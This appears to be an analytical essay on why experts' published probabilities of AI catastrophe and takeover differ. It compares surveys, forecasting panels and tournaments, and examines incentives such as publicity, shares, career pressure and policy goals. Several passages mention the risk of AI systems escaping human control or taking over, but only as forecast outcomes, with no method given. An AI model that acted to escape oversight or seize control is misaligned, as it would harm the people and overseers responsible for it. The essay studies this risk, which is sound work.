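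*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites this survey as evidence that differences in this exposure partly explain why experts disagree. This doesn't show whether the experts with more exposure or those with less are closer to the truth, since people who expect catastrophe are more likely to study it.

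Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used a different anonymous approach, the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk, read one another's reasoning and then revise their ratings. The experts did this over three rounds in late 2025, and the method is meant to limit pressure to conform, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes on current trends (MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*). Hinton's 10 percent was for the death of everyone, whereas an outcome in this exercise could count as catastrophic by costing more than $100 billion or by killing more than a million people, according to MIT Sloan.

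Some surveys ask about policy instead of probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Their answers don't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, since a respondent could favor slowing or stopping at a 1 percent risk or a 50 percent one.

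### Panels and tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute has run its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. The panel consists of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who predicted accurately in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words of explanation, so they probably thought more about their answers than they would have in an interview. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, nevertheless calls his own forecasts for it "rushed".

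The newest figures on catastrophe come from the ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Panelists estimated the probability of catastrophe separately for slow AI progress by 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median expert's probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe.

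| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent. The median probability of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. The Institute's summary reports these medians without the number of respondents or the response rate.

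In the Institute's earlier tournament on existential risk, organizers asked about the same 10 percent threshold without specifying a pace of progress. The median probability by 2100 was 12 percent among 30 AI experts and 2.1 percent among 88 superforecasters. The median probability that the human population would fall below 5,000 was 3 percent for the experts and 0.38 percent for the superforecasters. The superforecasters had the better record on short-range geopolitical questions, but nobody had tested them over such long periods.

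Tournaments usually reward accuracy, but a prize for accuracy about the year 2100 would come too late to influence most forecasters, and nobody could collect it if humanity went extinct. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has the same problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 Metaculus users' mean estimate of the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that.

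### Why the figures cannot be lined up

| Who | Event | Time limit | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 3 years | Fastest possible development | About 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | None | 5% |
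| Expert panel, 2026 (median) | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 | 10% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 (mean) | Extinction or near-extinction due to AI | 2100 | None | About 3% |

No two forecasters in the table give a probability for the same event over the same period. A takeover that leaves most people alive would count toward Christiano's estimate and perhaps the AI researchers', but not Hubinger's or the panel's. A disaster that kills a fifth of humanity would count only toward the panel's estimate, unless it also led to a takeover or permanent disempowerment.

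Time limits matter as much. Hubinger's figure looks equal to the panel's, but his is for a worse event within 10 years, while the panel's covers more than 70. For periods closer to his, the panel gave 1 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2050, assuming rapid progress. Hubinger and the median panelist therefore disagree much more than a comparison of the two figures would show.

### Shares, legal duties and attention

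Many of the people who make these statements have money at stake. In October 2026 Anthropic published the filing for its planned sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion. Staff who own shares gain if the sale goes well, but it is unclear which kind of statement about catastrophe would help. A warning suggests that the product is powerful, but it also encourages rules that would limit sales of the product.

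Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote in September that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of surviving. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still do so once the sale brought in billions. Writing the post did not require him to give up any shares, so it is weak evidence of how owning them affects what employees say.

The filing was under a different pressure, because investors can sue a company that fails to disclose an important risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) found that its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Length is a poor measure of candor, though, and the risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing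 company, is 50,400 words long.

Researchers who study the dangers of AI have an interest in making those dangers look large, because funders then have more reason to support their work. Christiano has incentives in both directions. He runs a center that works on the problem he warns about, but he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his podcast interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he argued that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. Patel notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen.

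Public attention is easier to measure. Hubinger's post, which gave a figure of more than 10 percent, had 40.2 million views when Zeteo collected it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied a few hours later that he did not know what his probabilities were for "literal extinction", and his reply had 506,000 views. Hubinger is more senior and posted first, so his figure cannot explain all of the roughly 80-fold difference in views.

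People who have left a company are under less pressure to protect it. Coxon made his accusations on the day he resigned. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, then wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. But current employees also spoke out, at least once a colleague had done so. Hubinger, Thomas and Wolfe were still employed when they posted, as was Anna Wang of Anthropic, who said that she was writing in a personal capacity.

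### Exaggeration or understatement

Critics say the industry's warnings of catastrophe serve its own interests. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that the choice between apocalypse and redemption "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines" while executives get "incredibly rich". Others call the warnings marketing, a charge familiar enough that Coxon wrote that his was "not a marketing stunt" and Thomas denied "galaxy brained marketing". Another criticism is that large companies want regulation that smaller rivals could not afford. *Pacing the Frontier*, which came from AI company employees, did ask for government action, but as a way to slow the leading companies, including the employees' own.

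Coxon makes the opposite accusation, that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, they give different answers to different audiences, which would be direct evidence of strategic bias. He worked with such people and so had a chance to hear them, but he was also explaining his resignation, and his post gives no names or probabilities. Hubinger's reply, "Jacob is correct here", supports Coxon's claim about what staff believe. It is weaker evidence that they hide it, because Hubinger was stating his own belief to millions of people.

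Critics of the share filing also think it says too little. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. According to the headline of Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, the filing "says little about the risks to the rest of us". Mills, however, thinks it contains "the wildest IPO risk factors in history". He and Mowshowitz can both be right, because Mills is comparing the filing with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz is comparing it with how dangerous he thinks AI is.

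The two accusations could also both be true. A company could attract investors by exaggerating how powerful its systems will become, and avoid frightening them by understating how likely those systems are to escape control.

### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet score the probabilities of catastrophe, but many of the same groups have also predicted AI progress, and some of those predictions can now be checked. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of such forecasts with events. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reasonable rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18. AI experts underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public, who had no companies to promote, underestimated it most.

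Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd was more bullish than most, but he still predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 percent by September.

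Other reviews of AI forecasts give a different impression. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close for the end of 2025. Forecasters expected 40 percent on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7, although they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, tracks the "loudest" predictions and counts one that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd asks how late it was. By August 2026 only one of the site's five settled forecasts had come true, and the misses included predictions by Amodei, Hinton, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

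The slow forecasts do not necessarily mean that disinterested people are worse forecasters in general. Progress was unusually fast over those 18 months, and a single surprise like this makes all cautious forecasts wrong in the same direction, as an unexpected boom does to economists' forecasts. Superforecasters have also adjusted their forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median.

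All these scores concern what AI can do, not whether it will cause a catastrophe, though the two are connected. Suppose a forecaster accepts the panel's medians of 2 percent by 2100 after slow progress and 10 percent after rapid progress, and treats these as the only two possibilities. If she gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, her overall probability of catastrophe is 3.6 percent. If events raise that chance to 80 percent, it becomes 8.4 percent. A forecaster who underestimated the pace of AI progress may therefore have stated too low a risk by her own reasoning. But the scores cannot be used to check whether 10 percent is the right figure after rapid progress, and much of the disagreement between forecasters such as LeCun and Yampolskiy may be about that figure.

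Even short-range probabilities of catastrophe are hard to score. If no takeover happens by November 2027, a forecaster who said 10 percent will have given that outcome a 90 percent chance, and one who said 1 percent will have given it a 99 percent chance. That result would favor the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

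## Which forecaster biases should be expected in public AI catastrophe estimates

A year without a catastrophe barely distinguishes a forecaster who said 10 percent from one who said 1 percent, so being judged on accuracy gives them little reason either to report honestly or to misreport. The studies of economists and analysts did not include AI experts, and nobody appears to have compared AI experts' public estimates with their private ones. The studies do identify conditions under which each bias appears, but only some of those conditions hold for people who state a probability of AI catastrophe.

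### Prizes for accuracy

A contest distorts forecasts when the result comes soon enough to matter and the winner is alive to enjoy it. For human extinction, a prize would favor low estimates. Suppose an expert believes the chance of extinction by some date is 10 percent, and a tournament will pay her the quadratic score for her stated probability y. She can collect only if humanity survives, so her expected payment is

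0.9 × (1 − y²)

The forecaster's expected payment is highest when she states a probability of zero, but stating 0 instead of 10 percent raises it only from 0.891 to 0.900, so she has little incentive to understate the risk. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most winning forecasters alive to be paid, but forecasts of such a disaster often run to 2050 or 2100, so payment could be decades away.

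Experts can earn a reputation sooner by forecasting AI progress than by forecasting catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 percent. Todd's review found that AI has since advanced faster than most experts expected. Those who predicted fast progress gain credibility from this, and some of it may carry over to their views on catastrophe, although Todd notes that experts have no track record in predicting artificial general intelligence. Forecasters hardly compete over catastrophe estimates directly, but competition over AI progress could still shift those estimates if forecasters exaggerate how fast AI will advance and then adjust their risk estimates to match.

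### Publicity for extreme estimates

Publicity is a more plausible motive because an expert can become the person journalists call for the gloomy or the reassuring view long before anyone knows who was right. Of the eleven named estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, five are between 10 and 30 percent, three are above 80 percent and one is below 0.01 percent. The people who gave the most extreme estimates may be seeking attention, but sincere people with unusual views would give the same numbers, and journalists would be just as likely to quote them.

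The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic suggests that attention depends less on the probability stated than on who is speaking. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his post passed 150 million views, though he is not known for any particular probability. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent also caused an uproar, but prominent figures had been giving similar estimates for years, as Axios notes in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). This time, Anthropic's head of alignment science was publicly backing a colleague who had just quit.

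Publicity seeking can raise the average even if it is equally common at both extremes, because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall. Suppose 100 experts all believe 5 percent, but to get attention, ten say 90 percent and ten say 0.01 percent. The mean rises to 13 percent, while the median stays at 5. However, a mean far above the median is not evidence of publicity seeking, since the 2023 survey of AI researchers had the same gap even though it published no names.

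Publicity probably distorts some estimates at both ends of the range. It more certainly influences which estimates the public hears.

### Career stage and separate consensuses

Established experts can disagree with their colleagues at less risk to their careers, so in economics one might expect them to be bolder than newcomers. This would require a consensus and someone who punishes departures from it. Named people's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from nearly zero to nearly 100%, so the field as a whole has no tight consensus.

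Theory also predicts little distortion when public information is imprecise. In the earlier reputation example, where clients trust the forecaster, an economist whose signal was 1.2 points above the public view shaded her forecast toward that view by 0.30 points. If public information were only a tenth as precise as her signal, she would shade it by 0.10 points.

That calculation assumes clients will soon see the outcome. Marinovic and colleagues argue that if clients never see it, a forecaster who cares only about her reputation will repeat the public view. They also cite studies of equity analysts that found more herding when uncertainty was greater and the forecast horizon longer. AI catastrophe involves great uncertainty and a long horizon, so the theory gives little reason to expect experts to report freely.

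Each workplace may also have its own consensus. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research and might then improve itself at an accelerating rate. Researchers at the leading companies said they discussed this regularly and that their leaders encouraged it. A PhD student said that academics who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher said that talking about it in a university could cost people funding.

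These interviews are suggestive but limited evidence. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, the questions were not mainly about probabilities of catastrophe, and the remark about funding came from someone outside academia. Still, the interviewees describe colleagues who approve of one view and look down on another, which is a condition reputational herding needs.

If experts shade their estimates toward those of their colleagues, groups will look more united than they are. Suppose three company researchers believe 5, 15 and 25 percent, and three academics believe 1, 5 and 12 percent. If each moves halfway toward their own group's average, the company researchers say 10, 15 and 20 percent, and the academics say 3.5, 5.5 and 9 percent. The group averages haven't changed, but the most worried academic now appears less worried than the calmest company researcher, even though the academic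 believes 12 percent and the company researcher believes 5.

Constantin reports that Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, said that more senior employees at AI companies were generally more concerned about extinction. Perhaps senior people feel freer to speak. But if company leaders encourage such talk, a senior employee who expresses concern is not dissenting from her colleagues. Nolan (2026) offers another explanation in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Those who stayed would now be senior and worried, even if nobody's views had changed.

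Long careers could also make experts reluctant to revise their estimates. Prendergast and Stole's theory predicts this for people who repeatedly make public judgements about the same unchanging quantity. Paul Christiano is a counterexample, since he said in September 2026 that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful near-term risk. But his case doesn't show how many other experts have avoided changing their minds in public.

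### Business interests

Affiliated equity analysts know which way their employers would like their forecasts to lean, but people who work on AI may not, and the preferred direction depends on who pays them.

**Company staff.** Some skeptics interviewed by Field and colleagues said that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do because they answer to investors. A frightening estimate could serve the same purpose, but it could also bring regulation, lawsuits and nervous investors. Axios reports that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a public-relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* said the warning could complicate the sale. According to Nolan, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading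 in November, then fell closer to $1 trillion. These figures can't show whether the warnings helped or hurt, because too many other things affect a share price.

In the earlier formula, a partisan forecaster adds b/2c to her honest forecast, so readers who know b can correct for the bias. For company staff, readers don't even know whether b is positive or negative, and b may differ between a sales executive and a safety researcher at the same company.

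Coxon's case is clearer than most. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused that company too. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was seriously worried, but not of how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

The expected bias among **funded safety researchers** is more clearly upward, because a larger risk attracts more funding. But many could earn far more at an AI company, so money is unlikely to be their main motive. Selection may matter more than misreporting. A safety researcher who came to believe that the risk was one in a thousand would have good reason to work on something else, which would raise the average estimate among those who remained even if everyone reported honestly.

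**Academics.** If university colleagues and funders look down on talk of catastrophe, academics have reason to give low estimates. Those whose grants are for AI safety have reason to give high ones. The interviews suggest a downward bias among academics in general, but a few remarks are weak evidence about a whole profession.

Lists of conflicts of interest tend to cover only some of the incentives that could bias a forecaster. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* flags people who lead or co-founded companies that build advanced AI, and calls this "an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty". It doesn't flag safety researchers whose grants depend on AI being seen as dangerous, or professors whose standing depends on dismissing the danger.

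One panel showed little sign that forecasters' employers affect their predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. But its published comparison covered nine AI-related measures for 2030, and in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* the organizers promised to add questions about risk. People may also have less reason to bias a forecast of AI adoption than an estimate of whether their employer's product will cause human extinction.

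Business interests plausibly affect what some people say, but readers can't tell whether to adjust an expert's estimate up or down just from knowing that the expert works for an AI company.

### Influence on policy

Public estimates of AI catastrophe most closely resemble forecasts meant to influence a decision. Many AI experts want governments or companies to act in a particular way, and some have access to the people who decide. In the referendum model, bias grows with the forecaster's influence and mainly affects predictions about the option whose outcome people are least likely to see. An advocate of AI restrictions can make this kind of prediction by saying what will happen if nobody acts, since nobody will find out whether she was right if governments do act.

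Experts often describe the risk if too little is done to prevent it. In September 2026 Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes an older survey of people working on AI safety and governance. Their median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe was about 10 percent, rising to about 25 percent if nobody made a directed effort to prevent it. An honest forecaster who thinks the effort is useful would also give a higher figure without it, so the gap is not evidence of bias. But if these experts did exaggerate, the model suggests they would do so in the 25 percent estimate.

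Exaggerating a probability is also safer than exaggerating a growth forecast. In the referendum model, the forecaster loses her whole reputation if the outcome contradicts her. Suppose instead that an expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 25 percent. Her audience is 95 percent sure that she means it, and sees a 5 percent chance that she believes 10 percent and is exaggerating. If no catastrophe follows, and the audience assumes that whatever she privately believed was correct, its confidence in her honesty should fall only to 94 percent.

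In the model, however, a forecaster prefers to distort the forecast for the less likely option, so an advocate who expects governments to do nothing would be safer exaggerating the benefits of restrictions than the dangers of inaction. In mid-2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, so neither kind of exaggeration is clearly safer. But forecasts about inaction often have deadlines decades away, so they may go untested even if governments never act.

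The same motive can push estimates down. People who oppose restrictions have reason to play down the risk of doing without them and to exaggerate their drawbacks. Advocates of restrictions may also understate their fears to be taken seriously. Suppose a legislator listens to estimates of up to 20 percent and dismisses anything higher as hysteria. An advocate who believes the risk is 60 percent and one who believes it is 8 percent may then both say 20 percent.

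Most AI experts who want restrictions presumably want them because they already think the risk is high, whereas a bank's stake in the Brexit referendum came from its business, whatever its economists believed about growth. Someone who privately put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent would have little reason to campaign for restrictions, unless they would hurt a rival or help an employer. So experts who want to influence policy are more likely to exaggerate their sincere views than to invent false ones, saying 25 percent when they believe 10, or "essentially zero" when they believe 1 percent. Because sincere beliefs about risk also affect which policies experts support, a correlation between their estimates and those policies is not evidence that they misreport.

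The model also implies that readers should be most wary of the most influential experts. This is awkward advice, since governments presumably listen to those experts because they know a lot.

### Why asymmetric loss does not justify a higher probability

Underestimating a catastrophe would be much worse than overestimating it, and some people might think this justifies a higher number. It can when the forecast is of a quantity. An engineer who must name one flood level for a dam's design should choose a level above the one she expects, because a dam that is too low does more harm than one that is too high. She can explain that she chose the number as a basis for the design.

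A probability offered as a belief has a different job. Policymakers combine it with what is at stake, and should take a precaution when

probability × loss prevented > cost of the precaution

If a loss would be 100 times the cost of the precaution against it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 1 percent. An expert who believes the probability is 2 percent can therefore argue for the precaution without claiming 20 percent. The calculation already includes the size of the loss, so raising the probability because the loss is large would count it twice.

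The double counting can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the loss is only 20 times the cost of another precaution, so policymakers should take it if the probability is above 5 percent. The expert believes the probability is 2 percent but says 10 percent to be safe. The policymakers then take the precaution, although at 2 percent it is not worth the cost by their own valuation, so the expert's judgement of its worth has replaced theirs.

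Fear of blame can produce exactly this kind of inflation. Suppose an expert's penalty is the squared distance between her stated probability and the outcome, but people blame her a times as heavily when a disaster happens as when it doesn't. If she believes p, her best statement is

y = ap / (ap + 1 − p)

If p is 2 percent and a is 5, she reports about 9 percent. The higher figure protects her but misleads the people who use her estimate, so it is strategic bias rather than prudence. Extinction forecasts would carry the opposite incentive, because nobody would be left to criticize the optimists if it happened, while the pessimists might face years of ridicule if it didn't. Fear of blame is therefore more likely to inflate estimates of disasters that most people would survive.

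Some estimates look cautious but are honest. An expert might be 90 percent sure that the risk is about 1 percent but see a 10 percent chance that her whole way of thinking is wrong and the risk is 50 percent. Her overall probability is then 5.9 percent, almost six times her best guess. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. An estimate reached by averaging over that uncertainty is a belief like any other, but readers should not treat it as a measured probability if the forecaster only means "I can't rule this out".

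### Sincere belief and inside knowledge

All these arguments start from what experts stand to gain, but an expert's beliefs may have determined where she works. Field and colleagues' interviewees said that "deep believers" often leave universities for the leading AI companies. If people who expect powerful and dangerous AI join the companies or safety groups while others stay in universities, estimates will differ between employers even if everyone is honest. The same problem arises when companies hire banks whose analysts already like them, but there is less evidence to resolve it for AI estimates.

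Sincere belief is a good explanation for what Anthropic's early employees say about risk, but it may be a weaker one for recent recruits. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that some people join for the wrong reasons, according to another *Scoop* by Mills (2026), which also reports that the company asks job candidates a blunt question about money.

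People with a stake in AI may also know the most about it. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies had seen that earlier objections to rapid progress "just turned out to be false". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. Everyone in the "concerned" group was an expert in the field, and the group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 20 percent. A reader who ignored everyone with a stake would exclude most of the people who have worked closely with the most advanced systems.

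But knowing a lot about how AI works doesn't guarantee good judgement about how it will affect the world. Underwriters' analysts also had close access to the companies they covered, yet investors who followed their recommendations did worse. Investors could soon check those recommendations against market prices, but there is no similar check on estimates of catastrophe. An expert's inside knowledge is a stronger reason to listen to her arguments about AI systems than to adopt her probability of catastrophe.

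Some experts may not have a settled belief to misreport. In a discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a critic argues that researchers will give a number when surveyed, but that it doesn't represent their own probability of catastrophe. Survey answers change with the wording of the question, which supports this. For such people, the gap between the honest and the published number has no definite size. Incentives could still shape the belief as it forms, and the expert would then sincerely defend the resulting number.

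### How to discount a statement

A reader can allow for these incentives without assuming that anyone is lying. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a particular expert privately holds a high estimate. Suppose also that the expert has a 90 percent chance of giving a high estimate in public if she holds one, and a 40 percent chance if she doesn't, because of publicity, policy goals or loyalty to her group.

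Out of 100 such experts, 20 privately hold a high estimate, and 18 of them say so. Of the other 80, 32 also say "high". The reader therefore hears 50 experts say "high", of whom 18 mean it:

18 / (18 + 32) = 36 percent

After the statement, the chance that the expert holds a high estimate rises from 20 to 36 percent. If only 10 percent of experts without a high estimate said "high", the chance would rise to 69 percent. An academic in a skeptical department may be closer to this second case than an advocate whose audience expects a warning.

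Statements against an expert's incentives are more informative. In the original example, only two of the 50 experts who don't say "high" privately hold a high estimate. When an expert under pressure to give a high estimate gives a low one, the chance that she privately holds a high estimate falls from 20 to 4 percent.

Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to fake than statements. If 20 percent of experts who hold a high estimate would give up valuable shares because of it, but only 5 percent of other experts would do so for some other reason, then seeing an expert do it raises the probability that the expert holds a high estimate from 20 percent to 50 percent.

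These figures concern what the expert believes, and inferring from that how dangerous AI is weakens the evidence further. Suppose the reader thinks there is a one-in-three chance that AI is highly dangerous. Suppose also that 30 percent of experts would privately hold a high estimate if it is, and 15 percent if it isn't, so that the overall share is again 20 percent. Learning that an expert privately holds a high estimate would raise the reader's probability from about 33 percent to 50 percent, but hearing her give a high estimate in public raises it only to about 37 percent.

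Nobody has measured the 40 percent in this example, and the answer depends heavily on it. The figure also differs between experts, so applying one discount to all of them would be a mistake. A reader also shouldn't count statements from ten colleagues as ten independent pieces of evidence, since the colleagues may share the same incentives and have learned from the same arguments.

### Verdicts

| Mechanism | Condition that drives it | Does the condition hold for AI experts? | Expected direction | Verdict and confidence |
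|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest for accuracy | A quick result and a living winner | Mostly not, though forecasts of AI progress do come due | Slightly down for extinction | Little effect; high confidence |
| Publicity | Attention for unusual views, whatever the outcome | Yes, for people who speak in public | Toward both ends, which raises the mean more than the median | Some effect, mainly on who gets heard; moderate confidence |
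| Reputation and career stage | A consensus, and people who punish dissent | Not across the field, but probably within workplaces | Toward the local consensus, perhaps less for senior people | Modest effect; low confidence |
| Business interest: company staff | Profits that depend on what the audience believes | Yes, but fear can help or hurt the company | Unclear | Plausible effect; low confidence in any direction |
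| Business interest: funded safety researchers | Funding that depends on the danger | Partly, though many could earn more elsewhere | Up | Some effect, hard to separate from selection; moderate confidence |
| Business interest: academics | Colleagues and funders who dislike talk of catastrophe | In some departments | Down, except where grants are for AI safety | Possible effect; low confidence |
| Influence on policy | A decision to sway, an audience that listens, and a forecast that few can test | Yes, especially for forecasts of what happens if nobody acts | Up for advocates of restrictions, down for opponents and for advocates who want to sound moderate | The most likely source of strategic bias; moderate confidence |
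| Asymmetric loss | An error in one direction costs more | Yes, but this justifies cautious policy, not a higher stated belief | Up where experts fear blame for missing a disaster, down for extinction | No justification for shifting a probability (high confidence); unknown how often experts do it |
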